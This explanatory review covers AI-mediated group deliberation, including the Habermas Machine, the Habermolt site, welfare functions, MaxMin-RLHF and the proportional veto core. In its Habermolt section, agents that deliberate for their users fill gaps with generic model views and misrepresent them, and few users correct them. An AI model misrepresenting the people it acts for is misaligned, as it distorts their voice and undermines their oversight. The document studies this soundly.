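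It is not entirely clear which part of the system contributed most to these ratings. According to the 2026 article by Tessler and colleagues, removing components one at a time showed that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. In the earlier study by Bakker and colleagues, selection contributed much less than fine-tuning. The reward model may have improved between the studies, or it may have worked better with ranking than with averaging.

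A small test with another model favours the more sceptical view. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a 2025 paper, ran the Habermas Machine's method on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and varied the number of drafts from 1 to 50. It scored statements using a measure based on how predictable they are to a language model, where lower is better. The score was 15.54 with one draft, which left nothing to choose between, and 15.55 with fifty, with no clear trend in between. No human rated these statements, so the test can't show which ones people would have preferred.

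### Critiques and changes of mind

The critique stage has better support. In the three main cohorts, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they did so merely because it came later and they had put work into it, the team ran another 50 groups in which everybody wrote critiques but some of the new statements ignored them. The groups still ranked statements that used their critiques above those that ignored them, even after the team controlled for length.

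Group members also agreed more on the issues at the end of a session than at the beginning. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on the two sides, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts. One person changing sides in a group of five typically changes the score by 40 points, so a rise of 8 points is equivalent to about one such switch in every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

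Participants' self-reports are consistent with a modest effect. They reported no change of view after 60.3% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group after 30.1%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Some people seem to have found that the statement expressed their existing view better than they had, or at least to have accepted its wording without changing their position.

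To test whether reading other people's opinions is enough to produce this convergence, the study had a separate cohort of 372 people rate each other's written opinions, with no group statements. Their group agreement fell by 0.5 points, well within the margin of error, and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the full procedure does more than show people each other's opinions. It doesn't isolate the effect of the group statement, because the comparison cohort also wrote no critiques and so spent less effort thinking about a possible compromise. It also doesn't show how the procedure compares with a conversation, in which people can answer one another.

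This convergence does not seem to require an AI mediator. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds in which the human mediator's statement won, views converged to a similar degree. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the process itself, in which a mediator consults each person privately and then proposes a common text.

Research on related uses of language models suggests that the models do not always bring people closer to agreement. *DeliberationBench*, a 2026 study, compared one-to-one conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue with each other. The polls narrowed the gap between the average views of Democrats and Republicans, but the conversations did not. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, also from 2026, groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. They clearly preferred a language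 model as facilitator to no facilitator, but it did not significantly increase their consensus. Neither study used a system trained to write statements for a group, so the findings do not contradict the Habermas Machine's results, but they limit how far those results extend to other uses of language models.

### How much the minority's opinions weighed

In 77% of the rounds in the main cohorts, people began on different sides. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, depending on the cohort, and ratings moved on average towards the majority's side. To test whether the machine caused this by writing statements that favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues measured where its statements lay between the two sides.

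The researchers represented each text as a 768-dimensional embedding. For each question, they also embedded one sentence that agrees with the position and one that disagrees, and measured where each text fell along the line between the two. They then looked for the weights on individual opinions that best reproduced where the group's statement fell, and added up the weights of the people in the minority.

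The minority made up 29% of group members on average. Its opinions had a combined weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements, matching its share, and 0.36 in the revised statements, with a standard error of 0.03. The first statements probably leaned towards the majority, the minority criticised them, and the revisions moved towards the minority's view. If the majority's opinions averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 (disagreement) to 1 (agreement) and the minority's averaged 0.2, the first statement would lie at about 0.63 and the revised one at about 0.58, a modest shift towards the minority.

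These positions are rough measures of stance. Across individual opinions, a text's position correlated at 0.64 with the stance its author had reported, and so accounts for about 41% of the variation in stance. The weights also measure wording rather than policy. The speed-limit statement quoted above might give the dissenter a fair weight because of its sentence on pollution, even though it rejects what the dissenter asked for. The weights are also averages across groups, so a minority can count for very little in some groups as long as it counts for more in others.

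The team found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group read and how far its members moved towards the majority. They concluded that reading such statements did not by itself cause the shift.

Larger groups may be harder to represent. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five but expected the method to scale to hundreds of people, since newer models can take in a thousand opinions at once. The 2025 study *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examined how well language models summarize that many opinions, using one question on tariffs and one on how AI changes life. Every model it tested represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The models wrote ordinary summaries, without a simulated election or critiques, so the Habermas Machine might do better. However, its balanced weights in groups of five do not guarantee that.

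Having an AI speak for minority members can also have drawbacks for them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a 2026 experiment with 96 participants, tested two kinds of help. When the AI produced counterarguments, discussions became more balanced and participants were more satisfied. When it passed on messages for minority members, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

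### A citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing platform. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people representative of the United Kingdom in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. There was no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, which citizens' assemblies normally include.

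Participants endorsed the statements about as much as before, and group agreement rose again. Because all groups had the same nine questions, Tessler and colleagues could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
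| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

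Groups that never meet could move in the same direction because deliberation leads people to the better-supported view, or because they all used the same language model and its statements favoured that direction. The team checked whether groups moved further towards agreeing with a position when more of the machine's statements fell on the agreeing side. The estimated link was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), and they take this as evidence against bias in the model. The evidence is weak, because the estimate is compatible with no effect and with one twice as large. A comparison group deliberating on the same questions without the machine would have been more convincing, but the assembly did not include one.

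Tessler and colleagues also note that the machine doesn't check facts, so misinformed opinions can lead to a misinformed statement, and that its users miss the gestures, tone and personal ties of a meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Some philosophers dispute that deliberation should aim at consensus.

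Members of the public may have reservations too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They judged the idea without seeing any AI-written statements, whereas the participants in the British experiments had already agreed to take part. Both groups' reactions could be sincere, and an organiser who wants a representative assembly would have to consider that people sceptical of AI might stay away.

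### Agents that take part for their users

Even with a fast mediator, people have to spend an hour writing, reading and ranking. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work by letting AI agents deliberate for their users. Michiel Bakker, who worked on both earlier systems, co-wrote the paper.

An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views in a text file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it has enough notes on. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may add a candidate statement, and ranks all the candidates. The Schulze rule determines the winner. When a new candidate arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents revise their rankings, and then recomputes the result. Users can edit anything their agent has produced,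 and a weekly email shows them one of the agent's actions that may have misrepresented them.

By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues first checked whether opinions in the same deliberation differed in the way one would expect if different people had written them. They measured the similarity between the opinions' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for opinions they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words.

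Longer notes did not make the agents' opinions more distinctive. If anything, agents with more text in memory wrote opinions slightly more like the others. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747). Most likely, the agents fill gaps in their notes with what a language model would say about the topic anyway. The comparison includes only 33 opinions that followed an interview, and people who complete an interview may already hold more distinctive views.

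An aggregation rule can only combine the preferences it receives, so if the ballots share a bias from the underlying models, the result may look like broad agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, a 2026 study, reports a similar problem, although a reasoning task has correct answers and a political question usually doesn't.

Low and colleagues also compared the statements that won on their site with those from nine other methods, over ten deliberations. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges. For each agent, a judge read the user's profile and opinion and chose which statement represented the user better, the method's or one written in a single call to a language model. It separately rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table gives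 the two judges' results, in that order, for three of the ten methods.

| Method | Preferred as more representative | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Single call to a language model | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single call, with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own process | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

The team concludes from these results that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly actionable, but the figures clearly support this for only one of the two judges. The idea is plausible, since naming a deadline or a responsible body gives people something to reject. But the other judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated specific statements almost as representative of users as Habermolt's, and far more representative than the vague baseline. The two judges differed by 61 percentage points on the same statements, so the sensible next step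 is to ask the users, which the study did not do. Replacing the Schulze rule with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same rankings changed little under either judge.

Users are supposed to correct their agents' mistakes, but they hardly ever did. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. When a user does correct an agent, the site usually updates the agent's memory but doesn't change the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. Low and colleagues point out that this problem is worse for more active agents, because their users have more old contributions to find and fix by hand.

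## Average approval or the least satisfied rater

Bakker and colleagues' consensus system returns the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. By that standard, B is the best statement in the speed-limit table. But B leaves two of the five raters neutral, while all five somewhat agree with C, so an organiser who worries most about the least satisfied rater would choose C. Both standards belong to one family of formulas from welfare economics.

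### A formula with a setting for inequality

A social welfare function turns the raters' individual utilities into one number for the group. Bakker and colleagues use the isoelastic family:

W = [ (1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i, n is the number of people, and α ≥ 0 sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean. At α = 1 the exponent would divide by zero, so W is defined as the formula's limit, which is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n utilities), also called Nash welfare. As α goes to infinity, W approaches the lowest utility in the group. *Optimal Voting* (2026) writes the same family with p = 1 − α, so the mean is p = 1 and Nash welfare is p = 0.

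Treating the ratings in the speed-limit table as utilities gives these values of W.

| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 4.60 | 5.20 | 5.00 | 3.40 |
| 1 (Nash) | 3.21 | 5.10 | 5.00 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 4.71 | 5.00 | 1.14 |
| infinity (minimum) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Of the two compromises, B wins when α is below 2, C wins when α is above 2, and they tie at 2. C always scores 5 because everyone gives it a 5. The Nash row ranks the statements by the products of their ratings, which are 343 for A, 3,456 for B, 3,125 for C and 49 for D. Neither camp's favourite, A or D, wins at any setting, whereas Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and the Schulze rule all choose A.

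The minimum depends only on the least satisfied person's rating, so it can't separate A from D. Leximin, a refinement that *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists among the welfare functions, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest ratings, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks A above D because A has two ratings of 1 and D has three.

### The case for each rule

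The usual argument for the mean is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) relies on it to justify average utility as the target of RLHF. Suppose that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Making the weights equal requires also assuming that everyone counts equally on a common scale. Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that the group ranks gambles by expected utility. A group might prefer tossing a coin for a single prize to simply giving it to one member, because the toss is fairer, and a weighted sum of utilities doesn't count that fairness.

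The minimum rule is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would hold in it. Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment and assumed an equal chance of being anyone. On that assumption, B has the higher expected rating, 5.2 against 5.0 for C. Rawls thought that people in this position should not rely on probabilities and should protect themselves against the worst outcome, which favours C. But his principle was about a society's basic institutions and goods such as income and opportunity, where a bad outcome can ruin a life. It's much less obvious that anyone needs the same protection against a paragraph they feel neutral about.

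Nash welfare takes its name from John Nash's work on bargaining. It depends on proportional changes, so raising someone from 2 to 4 matters as much as raising someone else from 3.5 to 7. Moving from B to C cuts three people's ratings by a sixth and raises two people's by a quarter. The product falls by about 10%, so B still ranks above C. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* notes that the geometric mean also reduces the influence of people whose values are much higher than everyone else's.

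### When one rater decides

Suppose 99 people rate B at 6 and C at 5, and one person rates B at 4 and C at 5. The minimum rule chooses C, which leaves 99 people one point worse off than under B and one person one point better off. It would choose C however large the majority was. If one rater's score for every option is the lowest in the group, or tied for the lowest, the minimum is always that person's score, so the rule picks that person's favourite.

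At other settings of α, the proportion of raters who dissent affects the choice. One dissenter among a hundred changes the choice from B to C only if α is above about 21.5. With one dissenter among five, the threshold is about 6.7, and with two among five, as in the shared example, it is 2.

When other raters hate what a dissenter wants, maximizing the minimum rating gives the dissenter something closer to a veto than to full control. Rater 4 can't get D, because the majority rates it 1. If rater 4 gave A, B and C a 1, all four statements would have the same minimum, and leximin would break the tie by choosing C.

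Members of the majority have the same power. Rater 1 prefers B to C, and could make B win by rating C at 3 instead of 5. Raters can manipulate the mean too. B has 26 points in total and C has 25, so rater 4 could make C win by rating it 7.

### Whether one person's 5 equals another's

An honest rater can also have this effect. Suppose rater 1 feels the same as raters 2 and 3 but marks more harshly, giving A, B, C and D ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 1. The minimum rule now picks B instead of C, although nobody's opinion has changed. The mean still picks B, with 4.8 against 4.6 for C.

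Each rule depends on a different part of the assumption that ratings are comparable between people. The table shows whether the group's choice can change when one rater uses the scale differently.

| Rule | Same amount added to all of one rater's scores | All of one rater's scores multiplied by the same number | Same order, different spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | No | Yes |
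| Minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda, Copeland, Schulze | No | No | No |

The mean adds up differences, so a harsh marker doesn't affect which option comes out highest, but someone who exaggerates every difference can. The reverse is true of Nash welfare. The minimum depends entirely on comparing one person's level of approval with another's, but it doesn't need equal steps on the scale, as long as everyone uses the scale in the same way. If going from 5 to 6 were worth only half as much as going from 4 to 5, C would overtake B on the mean, with a total of 25 points to 24.5, and would still have the highest minimum.

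The numbering of the scale also matters unless α is zero or infinity. If the labels ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, C would overtake B at an α of about 1.6 rather than 2. Every rating also has to be above zero, because a single zero makes the Nash product zero however much everybody else likes the statement. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) accordingly defines the family only for strictly positive utilities. Bradley–Terry reward model scores can be negative, so a developer has to shift or transform them first.

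Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a related family, due to Park and colleagues, that doesn't depend on the numbering. Written so that a larger k means more aversion to inequality, it is

W = −(1/k) · log[ (1/n) · Σ e^(−k·uᵢ) ]

The formula approaches the mean as k goes to zero and the minimum as k goes to infinity. In the speed-limit example, C overtakes B at k = log 1.5, or about 0.41, whether the scale starts at 0 or at 1. The formula doesn't need a common zero point chosen in advance, but a single harsh rater can still change the result.

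Rules based on rankings avoid all these problems. Many need only the share of raters who prefer each option in each pair, and Halpern and colleagues note that social choice theorists call these C2 rules. Tessler and colleagues moved the Habermas Machine to rankings partly for this reason. But rankings don't show how strong a preference is, and taking strength into account requires comparing it between people, at least roughly.

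### A test that found no difference

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of welfare function affected how people rated the results. Their system drafted statements as usual, then selected the ones whose predicted scores had the highest mean, the highest product and the highest minimum. Participants rated the selected statements, and the team calculated all three kinds of welfare from those ratings. Each selection method should have produced the highest welfare on its own measure.

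None of the three had the expected advantage. Only one comparison differed reliably from chance, and it went the wrong way, since statements selected by the mean had a higher minimum than statements selected by the minimum. With three pairs of methods and three measures there were nine comparisons, so one such result could easily be luck. (If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 95% level would be 37%.)

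One possible explanation is that the 16 drafts were too similar for the rule to matter. One model wrote them all from the same opinions, presented in a different order each time. But in the team's main evaluation, when a group was divided, the full system produced a statement with unanimous support in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for the same model without selection. The drafts therefore differed in ways that people cared about, although they may not have included a pair like B and C, where one pleases the majority more and the other protects the minority. Blair and Larson's *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* applies an egalitarian rule while the text is being written, so it does not rely on a fixed set of drafts.

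Those percentages also support the team's explanation that the objectives overlap. Selecting by the mean raised the share of statements that everyone accepted, which is what selecting by the minimum is meant to do. This can happen because a clearer or better argued statement can raise everyone's rating. In one example the team published, a group of four discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only one of them supported a ban. The full system's statement opposed it and got ratings of 5, 7, 3 and 7. The statement from the model without selection got 4, 6, 2 and 4. The first is better by the mean, the product and the minimum, even though the person who wanted a ban still somewhat disagreed with it.

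Small groups make such overlap more likely. In a group of five, the least satisfied member's rating counts for a fifth of the mean. If members' ratings varied independently along a bell curve, the correlation between a group's mean and its minimum would be 0.67 for groups of five and 0.23 for groups of a hundred. About half the groups in the main evaluation also had no dissenter on the question they discussed, which left little room for the rules to give different results.

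The reward model is another possible cause, because its errors affect the minimum more than the mean. Averaging five predictions cancels some of their errors, whereas taking the lowest tends to select the prediction with the largest downward error. If the true scores are equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum is about 1.5 times as noisy as the mean.

A deeper problem is that the reward model learns only from comparisons each person made between statements. Adding 10 to every score it predicts for one person would leave its predicted choices unchanged, so the data don't determine whether one person's scores are high or low relative to another's. Such a shift doesn't affect how the mean ranks the drafts, but the minimum can end up following whichever person the model happens to score lowest. This could explain why selecting by the minimum did no better even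 by its own measure.

If the objectives overlap, a developer can use the mean and lose little. If the null result instead comes from a poor reward model, a better one might reveal a real choice between the majority and the minority. To find out, a team could have people rate all 16 drafts and check whether the three rules then give different winners. Until someone does this, the null result is weak evidence that the rule doesn't matter, especially for groups larger than five.

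### Raising the worst-off group in training

Bakker and colleagues applied the minimum to individual people and finished drafts. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied it to groups of raters and used it to train the language model itself. Their objective is

π* = argmax over π of [ min over groups u of E(r_u) − β · KL(π, π_ref) ]

where E(r_u) is the average reward that group u's own reward model gives to the policy's answers, and the last term penalizes drift from the starting model (β is the strength of this penalty here). If the majority and minority in the speed-limit example were the two groups and there were no penalty, the model would always write C.

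Developers usually don't know which raters belong together, so the method learns the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. While training the language model, it repeatedly checks which group's average reward is lowest and adjusts the model to raise that reward.

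In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated the raters, and the team trained Tulu2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing. The team then measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table covers one of three pairs of groups, and the ratios give the relative sizes of the groups whose preferences were used to train each single reward model.

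| Training method | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

In all three pairs, the minority's win rate was 4 to 16 percentage points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward model trained on unequal groups. The majority's win rate was higher under the single reward model in three of these nine comparisons, by at most about one point.

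The majority appears to lose almost nothing, but the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points and a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. MaxMin-RLHF also seems to have learned its reward models from groups of equal size, which makes the 1:1 row the fairest comparison. Against that baseline, the second group gained 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points in the three experiments. The simulated groups wanted different styles of answer, and one answer can often suit two styles. The majority would probably lose more on questions where one group's gain is the other's loss.

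Later work found that the method works poorly for the small minorities it should help most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) attributes this to the separate reward models. A small group supplies few labels, so its reward model is inaccurate. In the paper's alternative, all groups share one layer of the reward model, which learns from everyone's labels, and each group has its own weights on top. The table shows the average score the minority gave each method's answers in two simulated tasks. Both groups valued short answers in the film-review task and correct answers in the mathematics task.

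| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods scored well below training with the minority's true preferences, which would have reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing a layer helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF was better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, probably because its separate reward model then had enough labels without the majority's. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that its results vary considerably between training runs. *MPO* (2025) also describes training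 with competing objectives as unstable, and as resource-intensive because it needs several reward models.

Srewa and colleagues object that using the minimum wastes information because each update ignores every group but one. Their method gives every group some weight, and gives more to groups whose rewards have been low so far. It keeps a running average h of each group's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and makes the group's weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). If there are two groups, one at 0.5 and the other at 0.6, the first gets 73% of the weight and the second gets 27%. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method goes back to a plain average.

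The method was tested on survey questions with three small language models, and the groups were countries or demographic groups. The worst-off group's score was up to 28% higher than with plain averaging, and the overall score was higher than with the minimum in most configurations. The scores measure how closely each model matched another model's predictions of the groups' survey answers, so no person judged the results.

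Real votes show a similar trade-off when the task is to choose among existing models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, to look for a mixture of models that does well even for the worst-served group. As the mixture gave that group more protection, its win rate with the group rose on held-out votes, while its win rate with the best-served groups fell modestly. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn groups had opposite preferences 42% to 47% of the time, typically because voters preferred one model on English prompts and the other on prompts in other languages.

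Training on the minimum also brings back the problem of comparing satisfaction between people. Chakraborty and colleagues fit each group's reward model only to choices made within that group, so a developer can't tell from the labels which group is worst off. The developer has to put the rewards on a common scale, and the choice of scale partly determines whom the method helps.

The developer also chooses how many groups to look for. If the method looks for two and 5% of raters hold a third view, it assigns those raters to the group whose preferences best predict their choices. Their preferences then become a small part of that group's average, so taking the minimum across groups doesn't protect them.

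## Guaranteed influence for minorities

A rule can also protect minorities without anyone deciding in advance which groups exist, by giving every possible group of raters influence in proportion to its size. Social choice theorists call this proportionality. In the speed-limit example, majority voting chooses A, and the two dissenters among the five raters have no influence on the result. The minimum rule chooses C, and would do so even if only one rater in a hundred dissented. A proportional rule should give the two dissenters some influence without letting them block everything they dislike.

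### The proportional veto core

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving groups the power to rule options out. With n raters and m options, a group of t raters can veto

v(t) = ⌈m · t/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A group blocks an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no group blocks.

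With five raters and four statements, one rater can't veto any statement, two can veto one, three can veto two, and four or five can veto three. Raters 4 and 5, the minority, both prefer B, C and D to A, so they use their one veto to block A. Raters 1 to 3, the majority, prefer A and B to both C and D, so they use their two vetoes to block C and D. Neither camp has enough vetoes to block B. The minority prefers only C and D to B, so it would need two vetoes, and the majority prefers only A to B, so it would need three. A group with members from both camps can't block anything, because the camps disagree about every pair, so B is the only statement left.

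B also has the highest average rating, but the core finds it from rankings alone, without assuming that one person's 5 equals another's.

Subtracting one in the formula ensures that all the raters together can veto at most m − 1 of the m options. Moulin proved that the proportional veto core always contains at least one option. He also showed that if a veto rule treats raters alike and never rules out every option, its core includes the whole proportional veto core. Such a rule therefore can't let groups block any option in the proportional veto core.

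Whether a minority should have such power depends on what the group is choosing. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) illustrates this with 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The core contains only b. If the options are presidential candidates, there is a good case for a, because 60% of the public would constantly oppose b. If they are meeting times, b is better because most people could attend, whereas a would leave the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, a is unlikely to stop the violence.

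This protection works only if the members of a minority agree on what they want to avoid. If rater 5 ranked D last instead of A, raters 4 and 5 could no longer block A. The core also depends only on rankings, so B would still win if the minority rated it 2 instead of 4 and their ranking stayed the same. A single rater has no veto when there are only four statements, but with the 16 drafts that the Habermas Machine generates, one member of a group of five could veto three.

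The core often contains several options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if a large number of voters rank a few options at random, about half the options are in the core on average. To choose one, they propose veto by consumption. All options start at the same size, and each voter eats their least favourite remaining option, at the same speed as every other voter. The last option left wins. In the speed-limit example, the three majority raters finish D first, and the two minority raters then finish A. C runs out next, when two thirds of B is still left, so B wins.

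Raters might lie to exploit the rule. If all the majority raters ranked B last in the hope of getting A, they would waste a veto on B and end up with C. Other lies can work, and Ianovski and Kondratev prove that a rater who judges the core by its worst member can efficiently compute a beneficial lie.

### Extending the core to unlimited statements

Moulin's formula counts options, but a language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements. Chooi and colleagues therefore weigh statements by how often a chosen source, such as a language model, would write them. Let μ(S) be the probability that a new draft belongs to the set S. A group T blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

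μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

If ε is zero, 40% of the voters can block a statement when they all prefer the same 60% or slightly more of what the model would write to it. The slack ε makes blocking harder. Some slack is necessary because, with infinitely many statements, everybody may always like some rarer statement better, and then every statement would be blocked.

The critical ε of a statement is the smallest slack at which no group blocks it, so 0 is the best possible value. If the four speed-limit statements are equally likely, the critical ε is 0.15 for A, 0 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.35 for D.

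Chooi and colleagues want this to replace the Schulze rule in the Habermas Machine. If a majority ranks some set of statements above all the others, the Schulze rule always picks from that set, however the minority ranks them.

Finding a statement in the core takes four steps:

1. Draw a large number of statements from the language model.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
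3. Remove that statement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

The number of statements and questions needed grows roughly as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of voters, so the method could in principle serve a whole country. But for ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements. No person could pick their least favourite from that many, so a model would have to predict the answers. Chooi and colleagues also describe a version in which voters only compare two statements at a time, but with 10,800 statements it would take about 58 million comparisons.

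Generating a suitable statement is much easier than identifying it. At least a share ε of the statements the model writes are always in the core with slack ε, so 30 drafts are enough to include one with 95% probability when ε = 0.1. But suppose half the voters prefer one of two statements and half prefer the other. The core then contains whichever statement the model writes more often. If the model writes them almost equally often, finding out which is more common takes about 1/ε² drafts, just as it takes many tosses to detect a slightly biased coin. Chooi and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer drafts in the worst case, and a similar argument applies to the number of questions put to voters.

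### A test with simulated voters

In practice, much smaller samples may be enough. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 voters with varied personal profiles. For each of six political topics, the model wrote one statement from each voter's point of view and ranked all 100 statements as each voter would. The team gave the voting rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then calculated the winner's critical ε using all 100 of each.

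They also asked language models, given varying amounts of information about the voters, to write a new statement, and repeated this test with voters who were all conservative. The table gives the average critical ε for some of the methods (lower is better).

| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Abortion, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | – |
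| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | – |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | – |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0080 | 0.2775 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0090 | 0.2313 |
| Model given 20 voter profiles | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.1751 |

Veto by consumption ranked first on every topic, as expected of a rule designed to pick from the core. Borda ranked second among the voting rules each time, and plurality did worse than a random choice. The order of the rules was the same on real election data.

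Schulze's scores were about ten times those of veto by consumption but still small. A critical ε of 0.01 means that nobody could block the statement if one voter in a hundred were left out of each group. Statement A in the speed-limit table scores 0.15, probably because its raters form two exactly opposed camps, unlike the simulated voters. The averages suggest that Schulze seldom does badly by this measure when opinions are varied, but it could still do badly when they are polarized.

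The results for conservative voters are more worrying. A language model told only that the topic was abortion wrote statements with a critical ε of 0.28, worse than a random statement. Giving the model the voters' profiles helped, but its critical ε was still far higher than that of veto by consumption. The models seem to have written statements that might suit the general public. An organiser who asks a chatbot for common ground could therefore get reasonable results with a typical group but poor results with an unusual one. All the voters were simulated, though, and the team identified the conservatives by searching their profiles for keywords.

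### Who decides which statements count

The proportional veto core's guarantee depends on the source of the statements. Chooi and colleagues regard this as an advantage over rules that treat near-copies as one option. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries, which the voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting summary, such a rule will choose it. Under the core, the minority can block that summary because they prefer 99% of what the model writes.

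But the same property can hurt a minority. Suppose the model adds two paraphrases of A to the four speed-limit statements, and the raters rank them next to A. The minority can now veto two of the six statements and the majority three. The minority vetoes two versions of A, the majority vetoes B, C and D, and the third version of A wins. Whoever controls the drafting model could use up a minority's vetoes this way, on purpose or by accident.

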